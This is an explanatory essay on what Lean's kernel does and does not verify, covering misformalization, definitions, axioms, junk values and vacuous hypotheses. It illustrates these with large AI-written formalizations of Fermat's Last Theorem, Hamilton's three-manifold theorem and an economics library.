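# How much human checking remains once proofs are machine-checked

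## What a proof checker establishes and what it leaves to people

A proof assistant is software that lets people write mathematics as code and checks every step of a proof. Much of the recent work on AI and mathematics uses Lean. Other proof assistants include Rocq, Isabelle/HOL, Agda, Metamath and Mizar (Rothgang 2026, *Introduction to Mathlib*). Machine checking predates the current interest in it. Rothgang dates the machine-checked proof of the four color theorem to 2005 and that of the odd order theorem, a major result about finite groups, to 2012.

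A proof assistant can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, which is a claim written in code. Because it has only the code, it cannot confirm that the statement matches the claim its author had in mind. Lean users agree on this but disagree about how much work it leaves for them. Their disagreement centers on what happens between typing a theorem and seeing the check mark beside it.

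### From source code to verdict

To prove something in Lean, a person imports the definitions and earlier theorems they need, writes a statement, and then writes a proof, usually with the help of tactics (small programs that construct pieces of a proof on request). A complete theorem can be very short:

```
theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) :=
  Even.add hm hn
```

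The name is `even_sum`. The round brackets hold the hypotheses that m and n are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and that both are even. The conclusion, that m + n is even, comes after the colon outside the brackets. The hypotheses and conclusion together make up the formal statement. Everything after `:=` is the proof, which here applies an existing theorem from Lean's library to the hypotheses that m and n are even.

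A theorem's name has no effect on what its proof establishes. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines for people who think they have proved a theorem, warns that anyone can write a complicated-looking statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove it without having proved anything about the Riemann Hypothesis. Beginners also confuse stating a proposition with proving it. Lean lets a user write down and name the proposition 2 + 2 = 5, but doing so does not prove it.

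Lean then processes the file in stages, which The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes. A parser first turns the characters into a tree. In the next stage, elaboration, Lean translates that tree into its core type theory, a much simpler formal language. The elaborator fills in the many details that mathematicians leave out when they write, such as which number system a numeral belongs to, which operation a plus sign stands for, and what a piece of notation abbreviates. It also runs the tactics and rewrites recursive definitions in terms of more primitive ones. For a theorem, it outputs both the fully spelled-out proposition and a proof term, a single expression that encodes the whole argument.

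The last stage is a check by the kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects a finished proof. In Lean's core theory, a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type, roughly as 7 is a term of the type of natural numbers. The kernel therefore checks a proof by type checking, which means working out the type of the proof term and comparing it with the proposition. If the two agree, Lean stores the theorem so that later proofs can cite it. The kernel doesn't find proofs or guess omitted details, so it can stay small. If a buggy tactic produces a bad term, the kernel will reject it. Lean's own kernel is a C++ program, and programmers have written independent versions in Rust and in Lean itself. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, says that writing another would take more than an afternoon but is within reach of "citizen scientists".

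The kernel checks only the elaborator's output, whereas a human reviewer normally reads the source file. If the elaborator fills in a missing detail in a way the author did not intend, the kernel will still accept the result as long as it is well formed and provable.

### How Lean comes to accept 3/2 = 1

*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives a simple example. An AI system formalizing 3/2 = 1.5 might omit the type annotation, which specifies what kind of numbers 3 and 2 are. Lean then treats them as natural numbers by default. The natural numbers don't include 1.5, and Lean's division on them discards the remainder, so 3/2 equals 1. The formalized proposition becomes 3/2 = 1, and the kernel accepts its proof.

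If the system had written `(3 : ℚ) / 2`, where ℚ means the rational numbers, division would have had its usual meaning and 3/2 = 1 would have been false and unprovable. In the first version, every component worked correctly. The elaborator applied a default, and the kernel verified that the equation holds for whole-number division. The problem was statement fidelity, which is whether the formal statement means what the person meant in ordinary mathematics. Yanahama and Sannai call such a result a "semantic hallucination". The older and plainer term is misformalization, which means a formal statement that Lean accepts but that doesn't express what the author intended.

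Anyone who sees 3/2 = 1 on a page will notice it, but the same default can cause errors that are much harder to spot. If x is a real number and an author types `x ^ (1/2)` to mean its square root, Lean by default takes the exponent as a natural number, where 1/2 is 0, so the expression equals 1 for every x. A tired reader could easily miss this in the middle of a long inequality, because the notation is correct in ordinary mathematical writing.

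### Definitions and the library behind them

The word `Even` in the theorem above is defined in code. Lean's library defines a number as even when it equals r + r for some r. The kernel checks that definitions are well formed, but it cannot check that `Even` matches what people mean by "even". If a project defined `Even` so that every number counted as even, `even_sum` would look the same and pass the same check, but it would be worthless. Definitions also rest on other definitions, down to the foundations, and a mistake anywhere in this chain can change what a theorem at the top means.

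Most people start the chain from Mathlib, Lean's large shared library of definitions and theorems, rather than build it all themselves. In August 2026 Rothgang put it at 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically. It had 770 contributors and 60 reviewers, 28 of whom were maintainers who could accept new material. Most projects, including Yanahama and Sannai's, treat Mathlib as part of their trusted base, meaning everything a reviewer accepts without reading.

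Mathlib contains formal statements of some famous claims for which it has no proof, including Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis. According to the Lean community's guidelines, the maintainers have checked that both statements are correct translations. For a theorem that Mathlib does not state, the guidelines require more than the kernel's acceptance of a proof. A Lean expert must also be able to confirm that the code matches the mathematical claim.

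### Axioms and "sorry"

An axiom is a statement that Lean takes as given, without proof. Adding one takes a single line. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* gives an example that declares a false statement as an axiom and, one line later, proves that 2 = 5. Any statement can be proved from a false assumption, and Lean cannot test whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest. A bad axiom can also look reasonable. Another example in the manual takes a principle about functions that treat lists of every type in the same way, which is sound for some programming languages, and derives a contradiction from it together with Lean's standard axioms.

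Lean has three standard axioms, and ordinary mathematics freely uses the ideas behind all of them. `propext` makes two propositions equal whenever each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes different objects equal in a new structure once a mathematician has declared that they should be treated as the same, as a twelve-hour clock does with 3 and 15. `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any type that has at least one, without giving a method for finding it. Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, remarks that the choice principle "magically produces 'data' from a proposition".

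Authors who want to leave a gap in a Lean proof write `sorry`, which lets them continue as though they had filled it. Lean's elaborator turns each `sorry` into a use of a special axiom, `sorryAx`. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom on which the theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. If the list contains only the three standard axioms, the proof is complete. If `sorryAx` appears, there is a gap, perhaps in a lemma several files away. Any other axiom is an extra assumption that the proof relies on. A reader can run this check in seconds without knowing any of the mathematics.

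### What acceptance means

When Lean accepts a theorem, the editor shows a blue double check mark next to it. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the mark means only that Lean has elaborated the statement using the notation and conventions in effect in that file and its imports, and that the kernel has accepted a proof of it from the definitions, theorems and axioms declared there.

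According to the manual, the mark is meaningful to someone who believes that the formal statement matches its intended informal meaning. That person must also trust that the people who wrote the imported libraries were honest, checked that their theorems express what they intended, and used no unsound axioms. For such a reader, the mark protects against unfinished proofs, a `sorry` in the theorem itself, and honest bugs in tactics. A `sorry` in an earlier theorem does not remove the mark, which is why the axioms are listed as well.

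The manual sets out stricter checks in order, each reducing how far a user has to trust whoever wrote the code. The strictest uses a comparator, a tool that checks that a submitted proof proves exactly a statement written down separately. The condition about meaning still applies to every check. Even for the comparator, the manual assumes that the separate statement is correct, and it advises anyone in doubt to investigate the statement and all the definitions it refers to, especially any custom notation.

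After the kernel has accepted a theorem, then, five things could still be wrong:

- The statement. Its conclusion may be weaker than the intended claim, or simply different, as with 3/2 = 1.
- A definition. A familiar word may stand for something unfamiliar, at any depth of the chain.
- A hypothesis. An extra assumption can shrink a theorem or empty it altogether. A theorem about all natural numbers below zero is true whatever it concludes, since there are none.
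- An added axiom. The proof may rest on an assumption that is false, or that amounts to the claim itself.
- The software. The kernel could contain a bug, or hostile code could interfere with the check or with how the statement appears on screen.

Software can check some of these. One command reveals an added axiom, and other software can recheck the proof checker. But someone who knows what the theorem was supposed to mean has to compare the statement, definitions and hypotheses with that meaning.

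### Why the question became pressing

For most of Lean's history, the people who wrote a proof had also written the statement and definitions, and had worked with them for months. One large example is the formalization of Carleson's theorem, a hard result about Fourier series. Rothgang dates the formalization to 2025. Its 28 contributors worked from a detailed proof in ordinary mathematical prose and wrote between 35,000 and 40,000 lines of new Lean code. Contributors to such a project have a fair chance of noticing a wrong definition, because sooner or later one of them finds that they can't prove an expected fact about it.

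AI systems have made it possible to write a proof without that kind of acquaintance with it. Lean's timeline records that in July 2025 two systems that work in Lean reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, reached gold level, and ByteDance's Seed Prover reached silver. A year later the proofs were much longer. An internal model at the AI company Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in more than 13.4 million lines by the count in Xena's *FLT* (2026). In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading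 one line a second, day and night, a person would need about five months for the Fermat code and more than six for the Riemann code.

Nobody will review proofs of that length line by line. The Lean manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead, and it places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. A reader of such a proof can't rely on its author's good faith, and often nobody has worked with the definitions long enough to notice that one is wrong.

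There are three views about what people must still check. The least demanding is that they need to read only the final statement, because the kernel has checked the proof, so a person who trusts Mathlib can stop after reading the theorem itself. Others hold that experts must also review the definitions and assumptions, because the theorem's meaning depends on the code behind it. Rothgang reminds his audience of this when discussing papers with certified proofs: "You would still need to review the definitions!" The most demanding view is that checking includes understanding, so a proof that no person can follow remains partly unchecked even if the kernel accepts it. The Riemann proof was in that position when the mathematician James Maynard noted, in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that no human yet fully understood it.

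## The view that only the final statement needs reading

The statement of a theorem usually fits on a few lines, however long its proof is. If the proof doubles in length, the kernel has more to check, but a person who reads only the statement has no more to read. The least demanding of the three views is based on this difference, and its holders expect review to take little effort even when AI systems write proofs of millions of lines.

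Ordinary refereeing takes more work as proofs get longer. Anthropic gives the example of Andrew Wiles, who presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Several mathematicians began checking it, and two months later one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles spent a year repairing it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor, and published a 129-page proof in 1995. Nobody doubted what the theorem said. The reviewers' work went into the steps of the argument, which a kernel can check.

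### The argument from short statements and long proofs

Garg (2026), in *ECONCSLIB*, states this view most directly. EconCSLib is a Lean library of formalized research papers on economics and computation, a field that studies auctions, voting and matching markets. It covers 20 papers in full and 4 in part, in 986,391 lines of Lean, and two of the papers took well over 100,000 lines each. AI agents wrote the code, and Garg says he has not written a single line. He writes of such proof code that "no human needs to check these lines". In his view, a person has to check only a compact file for each paper, containing its definitions and theorem statements without the proofs. He likens this to checking that someone has written a theorem down correctly.

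Garg also explains why a second AI system can't replace the kernel. A language model can find errors in a mathematical argument, but its failure to find any is not enough evidence that there are none.

Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, make the same case to engineers who work on system identification, the building of mathematical models from measured data. They write that "the agent itself need not be trusted", because Lean accepts a proof only after the kernel has checked every step. An AI assistant wrote their Lean code, and they reviewed the statements. Their template has other engineers write the statement first, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and compare it symbol by symbol with the claim on paper before anyone works on a proof. Reviewers can then put the effort they save on line-by-line checking into judging whether a result is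 significant and its proof insightful.

A formal statement can also be more informative than the one it replaces, because it has to list every assumption the proof needs. Mejari and colleagues formalized a lemma from a standard 1999 textbook by Lennart Ljung. The lemma says that when random noise passes through a filter, the original noise can be recovered from the output under certain conditions. One step of the textbook proof reorders an infinite double sum, which Lean would not accept without a justification. While looking for one, they found a counterexample. If the filter subtracts half of the previous input value from the current one, and the input halves at every time step, the output is always zero and the input cannot be recovered from it. This input hardly resembles random noise, and the lemma does hold with probability one, but a reader of the textbook might suppose that it holds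 for every possible input. The Lean version states the weaker conclusion and the condition it depends on.

Both papers accept that a person must still check the statement, and Garg says the paper's own definitions must be checked too. Both claim that this work is small and does not grow with the proof.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

The largest test of that claim so far is Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced on September 4, 2026. The theorem says that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote the Lean proof between August 7 and August 17. They worked on Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab (2026), which describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Each agent could pick a statement, prove it from the statements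 below it, and leave those for other agents to prove.

Earlier attempts without the platform failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. With the platform, they proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses about 29,500. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a companion document, the proof files also contain about 533,000 smaller supporting lemmas. The total is about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate.

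People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote all the other statements and checked one another's.

A "Proved" mark on the platform means that each piece follows from the pieces directly below it, so the team still had to check that the pieces formed one proof. They recompiled every theorem outside the platform and then built the whole tree as a single Lean project. The build would have failed if the final theorem had depended on a `sorry` or on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. The project also derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' theorem, and a comparator confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement. A person can therefore learn what the 13 million lines establish by reading the statement in Mathlib.

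### Reading Mathlib's statement down to the numbers

Lean's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, a page in a set of benchmark problems, gives the claim in one line:

```
theorem fermat_last_theorem : FermatLastTheorem
```

The word on the right carries all the meaning, so the reader has to look it up. Mathlib builds it from three short definitions:

```
def FermatLastTheoremWith (R : Type*) [Semiring R] (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
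  ∀ a b c : R, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

def FermatLastTheoremFor (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  FermatLastTheoremWith ℕ n

def FermatLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n ≥ 3, FermatLastTheoremFor n
```

It is easiest to start at the bottom. `FermatLastTheorem` is the proposition that `FermatLastTheoremFor n` holds for every n from 3 upwards (∀ means "for every"). `FermatLastTheoremFor n` is the claim for a single exponent, and it takes a more general definition and applies it to the natural numbers, ℕ. That general definition works for any semiring, meaning any number system with addition and multiplication that behave in the usual way, whether or not it has subtraction. With ℕ in place of R, everything collapses into one line:

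```
∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The arrows mean "implies". In English, the statement is that if n is at least 3 and a, b and c are natural numbers other than zero, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. The statement needs the three conditions about zero because Lean's natural numbers start at zero, as the notes in Lean's *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* explain. Without these conditions, 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ would be a counterexample.

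A reader who wants to go further can look up the remaining symbols. Lean defines a ≠ b to mean that a = b implies a contradiction. It builds the natural numbers from zero and an operation that gives the next number. Adding zero to m gives m, and adding the number after k to m gives the number after m + k. Multiplication is repeated addition, and a power is repeated multiplication that starts from m⁰ = 1. Mathlib states the general definition for every semiring, so a reader has to trace the plus and power signs through some abstract algebra to get to these rules. Most readers trust the library for that part. The statement contains no division or subtraction, so the kind of rounding that turned 3/2 into 1 can't occur.

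Mathlib also contains theorems that test the definition. The *Documentation Verification Report*, an index of Mathlib's contents, lists proofs that the claim fails for exponents 1 and 2, and that it means the same thing over the natural numbers, the integers and the rationals. The claim should fail for exponent 2, since 3² + 4² = 5², and the proof that it does rules out a definition accidentally written to be true of every exponent.

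Even a line this short has to be read. If the last definition said `n ≥ 2`, the proposition would be false, and the kernel would reject any proof of it. If it said `n ≥ 4`, the proposition would be true but weaker than Fermat's, and the kernel would accept a proof of it, but anyone who knows the theorem would see the difference at once.

### Why the rest of the code can go unread

The proof relies on its own definitions of advanced notions such as modularity, a property of certain curves that was central to Wiles's argument. Many of these definitions are narrower than the ones mathematicians use. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude wrote that "our restricted intermediate definitions cannot weaken the final statement". This is correct because the final statement mentions none of them. If the agents had defined modularity wrongly, either a later step would have failed and there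 would be no proof, or the steps would still have led to a contradiction from aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and Fermat's claim would still hold.

On the last day of the run, one agent approved a lemma that was false as written. Another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. If nobody had caught the mistake, the agents could have wasted hours trying to prove the lemma, but they could not have succeeded, assuming Lean is sound. In an ordinary paper, a false lemma with a plausible proof can be published and invalidate every proof that depends on it.

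The same reasoning applies to gaps between cases. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, writes on his blog Xena that the new argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above. An earlier formalization covers the smaller ones. A referee reading the proof on paper would have to check that the two parts leave no exponent out. Someone who reads "for every n ≥ 3" in the formal statement doesn't have to, because the kernel has already checked it.

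This protection extends only to the final theorem. The repository uses famous names, including Ribet's theorem and the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, for restricted versions of those results. According to its documentation, none of these "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". Anyone who wants to reuse one has to read its statement and the definitions it depends on.

### What Buzzard made of it

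When Anthropic sent Buzzard its proof, he compiled the code, ran comparator on it, and reported that it "checks out". He called the proof gigantic. On a 96-core machine, it takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, and Lean can be sluggish when moving between files even with 500 gigabytes of memory. He found the web pages Anthropic supplied easier to explore than the code.

He wrote that we learn "essentially nothing" about mathematics from the work. He was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was correct. The formalization follows a 1995 exposition rather than the modern proof his own project uses, and he judged that it follows the early literature faithfully and "adds nothing". But he was enthusiastic about what it shows AI systems can now do. He expects them to formalize new research as it appears, expose papers that assume results "known to the experts", and make reviewing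 far less painful.

Buzzard also looked for signs of cheating. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he asked an AI agent to flag every line in the repository that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent flagged about 100 lines, which defined a convenience tactic. He therefore inspected fewer than one line in 100,000 for this purpose, and concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely. This is close to how a reviewer should work under the statement-only view.

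Few people would want to read the rest of the proof. Claude's assessment describes the code as "not readable as mathematics", and Anthropic released it without comments and with machine-generated names. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and more than 300 files redeclare the same basic lemma. None of this affects whether Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms, but it matters for Buzzard's remaining work, which includes adding fundamental objects of number theory to Mathlib and building a document in which people can explore the modern proof. Anthropic agrees that a formal proof should not replace an exposition that people can understand.

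### The conditions the argument needs

Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually good case for this view. Its vocabulary is familiar to anyone who has learned about powers at school. Best, Birkbeck and colleagues (2025), in *A complete formalization of Fermat’s Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean*, proved a special case of the theorem, and their statement shows how quickly this advantage can disappear:

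```
theorem flt_regular {p : ℕ} [Fact p.Prime] (hreg : IsRegularPrime p) (hodd : p ≠ 2) :
    FermatLastTheoremFor p
```

The conclusion is Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem for a single exponent. The hypothesis `IsRegularPrime p` means that p does not divide the class number of the number system obtained by adding a p-th root of 1 to the rationals. The class number measures how badly unique factorization fails there. To check this hypothesis, a reader has to understand Lean's versions of all these notions. If a mistake in them meant that no prime counted as regular, the theorem would still be true but would apply to no primes. Best and colleagues still found their statement very easy to formalize. They contrast it with the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a Lean project on a theorem from recent research, where the statement was hard to write.

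The argument also depends on a library that other people have vetted. Before Claude's run began, Mathlib's maintainers had checked its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Best and colleagues had built on it. EconCSLib offers less assurance, because much of its supporting code has not been validated by anyone. For example, one of its theorems is that a certain quantity is convex, meaning roughly that its graph curves upwards, and the theorem uses the library's own definition of convexity. A reader can see that the formal statement and the original paper both claim convexity, but as Garg points out, someone still has to check that the library's definition is correct. Moving such definitions into Mathlib would put them in front of expert reviewers, but those reviewers already have a backlog of around 3,000 proposed changes, according to The Next Web.

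Whoever checks the final statement has to be able to read Lean. For the Fermat statement, a mathematician needs to learn a handful of symbols and the fact that ℕ includes zero. Garg's library, EconCSLib, has a review dashboard for people who don't know Lean, but he admits that he could not easily tell whether the library's definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options, matches what researchers mean by the term. Reviewers have made little use of the dashboard, so for most of the 20 papers that EconCSLib lists as fully formalized, people have not yet done the short check that this view still requires of them, and the library relies on an AI judge instead.

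## The view that definitions and assumptions need expert review

Anyone who reads a formal statement can have the trouble Garg had with Thompson sampling. The words look familiar, but each has only the meaning its definition gives it, and that definition may be in another file. Mathematicians who are concerned about this want an expert to read the definitions and hypotheses as well as the theorem.

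### A theorem that reads like Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone sends a colleague this file, with a complete proof where the dots are:

```
namespace Project

def Prime (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ d : ℕ, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (hn : n > 2) (heven : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, Prime p ∧ Prime q ∧ p + q = n := ...
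```

The symbol ∣ means "divides", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ∃ means "there exist". In English, the theorem is Goldbach's conjecture word for word. Under the definition above it, a number is prime if it is divisible only by 1 and itself, which is how many people would define a prime.

The number 1 fits that definition, because its only divisor is 1. Mathematicians don't count 1 as a prime, and Mathlib's `Prime` excludes it. But inside a namespace, which is a named section of a file, Lean uses the local definition instead of Mathlib's.

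With 1 allowed as a prime, the theorem is weaker than Goldbach's conjecture, because any even number that is one more than a prime satisfies it automatically. For example, 98 = 1 + 97. If some even number were not the sum of two actual primes, but the number just below it were prime, Goldbach's conjecture would be false and the theorem in the file could still be true.

The kernel would accept a proof of the weaker theorem, and `#print axioms` would show nothing unusual. A comparator would detect the difference if someone had written the target statement with Mathlib's `Prime`, but not if the target contained the same faulty definition. Without a correct target statement, someone has to read the line defining `Prime` and think to try n = 1.

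### The Lean community's five questions

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks anyone who claims a proof to answer five questions:

- Is the code in a proper Lean repository? A single file isn't enough, because Lean and Mathlib change quickly and the repository records which versions the author used.
- Does the repository compile without errors?
- Does the build include the file that contains the main theorem? If not, a successful build is no evidence for the theorem.
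- Does the proof use only Lean's standard axioms?
- Does the code prove what its author claims?

A computer can answer most of this list, but the page describes the last question as "more complex than it seems".

The page warns about misleading notation as well as misleading theorem names. Lean lets users override the natural numbers or the basic operations on them, so someone could easily prove a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something different. For example, if a file redefined aⁿ to equal 1 for every a and n, Fermat's claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ would become 1 + 1 ≠ 1.

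### Junk values

Readers can also misunderstand definitions that work exactly as intended. A Lean function has to return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib sets 1/0 = 0, although ordinary mathematics leaves division by zero undefined. Subtraction on the natural numbers returns 0 when the answer would otherwise be negative. Lean's *Natural numbers* documentation page gives 5 − 10 = 0 as an example and notes that the same subtraction on the integers gives −5. Lean users call these arbitrary results junk values.

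In *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, Boldt (2025) asked whether a division by zero could go unnoticed in a long proof. Jireh Loreaux replied that it can't make a proof invalid, and he invited Boldt to try writing 1/(2/3 + 4/5) with a form of division that accepts only nonzero denominators. The user has to prove that 3, 5 and the sum in brackets are not zero before the expression makes sense. Mathlib's usual division doesn't require such proofs, but the theorems about it do. To replace a/a with 1, for instance, a user must prove that a is not zero. The well-known false proofs that 1 = 0 fail in Lean at the step where they cancel a zero.

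Bhavik Mehta, another participant, located the danger in correct proofs of dubious statements. Here is a small one:

```
∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0
```

In ordinary mathematics, no real number has a reciprocal equal to zero, but in Lean the reciprocal of 0 is 0. Similarly, 3 is a solution of 2 − x = 0 in Lean's natural numbers, because 2 − 3 is 0 there. Boldt wrote that when he sees a/b = 0, he concludes that a is zero and doesn't consider that b could be zero.

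A junk value could have affected formal statements of the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, apart from a known family at the negative even numbers, lie on the line of complex numbers with real part 1/2. The function is undefined at 1, but Mathlib assigns it the value (γ − log 4π)/2 there, which is about −0.98 (γ is a constant of about 0.577). If that value had been zero, 1 would have been an extra zero off the line, and some innocent-looking formal versions of the hypothesis would have been trivially false. James Hanson pointed this out to Boldt and credited Loeffler and Stoll (2025), whose paper *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* reports on the project that defined the function and stated the hypothesis for Mathlib. Mathlib's statement explicitly excludes the point 1, although this turned out to be unnecessary.

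Sometimes a reader can't resolve the doubt from the statement alone. Mathlib gives the value 0 to the integral of any function that can't be integrated. Boldt found a change-of-variables formula that equates two integrals without requiring that either exist. He worried that one integral might be 0 only because it didn't exist, while the other existed and equaled 0. Sébastien Gouëzel answered that a companion theorem, which comes just before the formula in Mathlib but isn't mentioned in it, rules this out by showing that if either integral exists, so does the other.

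Avoiding junk values can also produce odd results. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean*, a collection of machine-checked curiosities, includes a theorem that two minus three equals infinity. It uses a version of subtraction that returns "no result" when the answer would be negative, and Mathlib encodes "no result" and infinity in the same way.

### Hypotheses that nothing satisfies

A theorem about natural numbers below zero is obviously empty. Other theorems are empty in ways that are harder to see, because each hypothesis is reasonable and only the combination is impossible. Consider a theorem that begins like this:

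```
theorem example_theorem (F : Type) [Field F] [Finite F] [CharZero F] : ...
```

`Field F` makes F a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. `Finite F` gives it finitely many elements. `CharZero F` makes the sums 1, 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all different. Mathlib uses each of these conditions constantly, but the last two contradict each other, because a system with finitely many elements can't contain infinitely many different sums. No F satisfies all three, so a theorem that assumes them can have any conclusion, including the Riemann Hypothesis, and the kernel will accept a short proof of the theorem.

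An axiom report won't reveal an assumption written as a hypothesis, because the assumption appears only in the theorem's statement. If nothing satisfies all the hypotheses, the theorem is empty. A reviewer can rule this out by asking for an example that satisfies them all, and Lean can check the example.

Hypotheses can also assume too much without being impossible. Chow, Liao and Qin (2026), in *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem*, warn that Lean correctly proves "P implies P" for any P. Few people would miss that circularity when it is written out, but Lean authors often bundle many pieces of data and conditions into a structure with a single name, and one of those conditions may be equivalent to the theorem's conclusion. A reader who doesn't check the structure's definition will see what looks like an ordinary hypothesis.

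### Hamilton's theorem in 1.95 million lines

Chow and colleagues faced all of these risks on a large scale. Their subject is a theorem Richard Hamilton proved in 1982 about closed three-manifolds, which are spaces of finite size and without an edge that look like ordinary three-dimensional space near every point. A metric on such a space is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and its Ricci curvature is a kind of average of how the space bends. Hamilton showed that if a closed, connected three-manifold has a metric with positive Ricci curvature everywhere, it also has one whose curvature is the same at every point and in every direction, like a sphere's.

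AI agents helped to write the Lean development, which has 1,945,081 lines, including 57,317 copied from elsewhere. For code of this size, the authors call line-by-line human inspection "neither a realistic nor a meaningful acceptance criterion". Without some repeated arguments, the final statement is short:

```
theorem hamilton_positive_ricci
    (hM : isClosedThreeManifold) (hpos : admitsPositiveRicci) :
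    admitsConstantPositiveSectionalCurvature ∧ isSphericalSpaceForm
```

The project defines all four of these long names itself. The second hypothesis unfolds to the claim that M has a metric for which Ric(v, v) > 0 at every point and for every direction v other than zero. The words "other than zero" are necessary because Ric(0, 0) is 0 for every metric. Without them, no metric would qualify and the theorem would apply to no manifold.

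The project defines Ric using the Levi-Civita connection, which compares directions at neighboring points, and builds that connection from the metric with a textbook formula. It also had to construct the bundles of tensors in which curvature takes its values. The authors call this construction "part of the theorem statement itself", so a reader can't set it aside as proof code.

### How the authors checked it

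The kernel provides the first layer of assurance. Besides checking each step, it rejects a theorem that cites itself as its own proof.

Lean's `#print axioms` command listed exactly the three standard axioms for each of five main theorems, including the one above.

A theorem's axiom report covers only what its own proof uses, so the paper treats a search of the surrounding code as a separate check. This search can cover everything Lean imported while compiling the theorem, or every source file in the repository, including copied and generated code. The paper cautions that a clean axiom report for one theorem does not certify either of these.

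They also tie every claim to a fixed release of the code and to particular versions of Lean and Mathlib, so anyone can repeat the checks on the same source. Without this, a clean axiom report could be attached to a statement that someone had since changed.

None of these layers tests whether a statement has the intended meaning, so the project's current workflow has one AI agent attack proposed statements. The agent assumes that a statement is false, empty or wrongly scoped, and looks for degenerate examples, mistakes at the ends of time intervals and missing "nonzero" conditions. If it claims a counterexample in Lean code, another agent reruns the code before anyone changes the statement. A failed attack doesn't count as evidence that a statement is true, and the paper doesn't claim that every earlier part of the project went through this process.

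The last layer is human review. According to Chow and colleagues, people must check that:

- the definitions match the intended geometry;
- the theorems have the hypotheses the authors advertise, and "for every" and "there exists" in the right places;
- conventions, such as the sign of the curvature, are consistent;
- copied and generated code has a correct record of where it came from.

The paper describes in detail one such review, of the short-time existence theorem. This theorem guarantees that any smooth metric on a closed manifold can start to evolve under Ricci flow, Hamilton's equation for smoothing out curvature. The reviewers looked for hypotheses that already contained the conclusion and found none. They also found that a plausible account of their own proof was wrong, because the proof never used a general existence theorem that had seemed to be its main step.

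That review did not cover every definition in Hamilton's theorem, but the project contains other evidence about those definitions. One of its theorems shows that the two conclusions, constant positive curvature and being a "spherical space form", are equivalent for closed, connected three-manifolds. The second conclusion describes the manifold as a sphere with certain points glued together, so a mistake in either definition would probably have broken the equivalence. The project also includes proofs that its Levi-Civita connection has the two properties that textbooks use to characterize it, and that only one connection has both. A geometer can read those short theorems instead of the construction, but still has to know what the properties should be. Chow, who co-wrote a multi-volume reference work on Ricci flow, is better placed than most to judge that.

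### When Mathlib's definitions are enough

People who want to read only the final statement can answer much of this by pointing out that Mathlib's definitions have had many readers and, perhaps more importantly, many users. If Mathlib had counted 1 as a prime, someone would soon have failed to prove that every number factors into primes in only one way, since 6 would be both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. The same mistake might go unnoticed in a project that uses its own `Prime` for one theorem, because nobody may ever try to prove unique factorization there.

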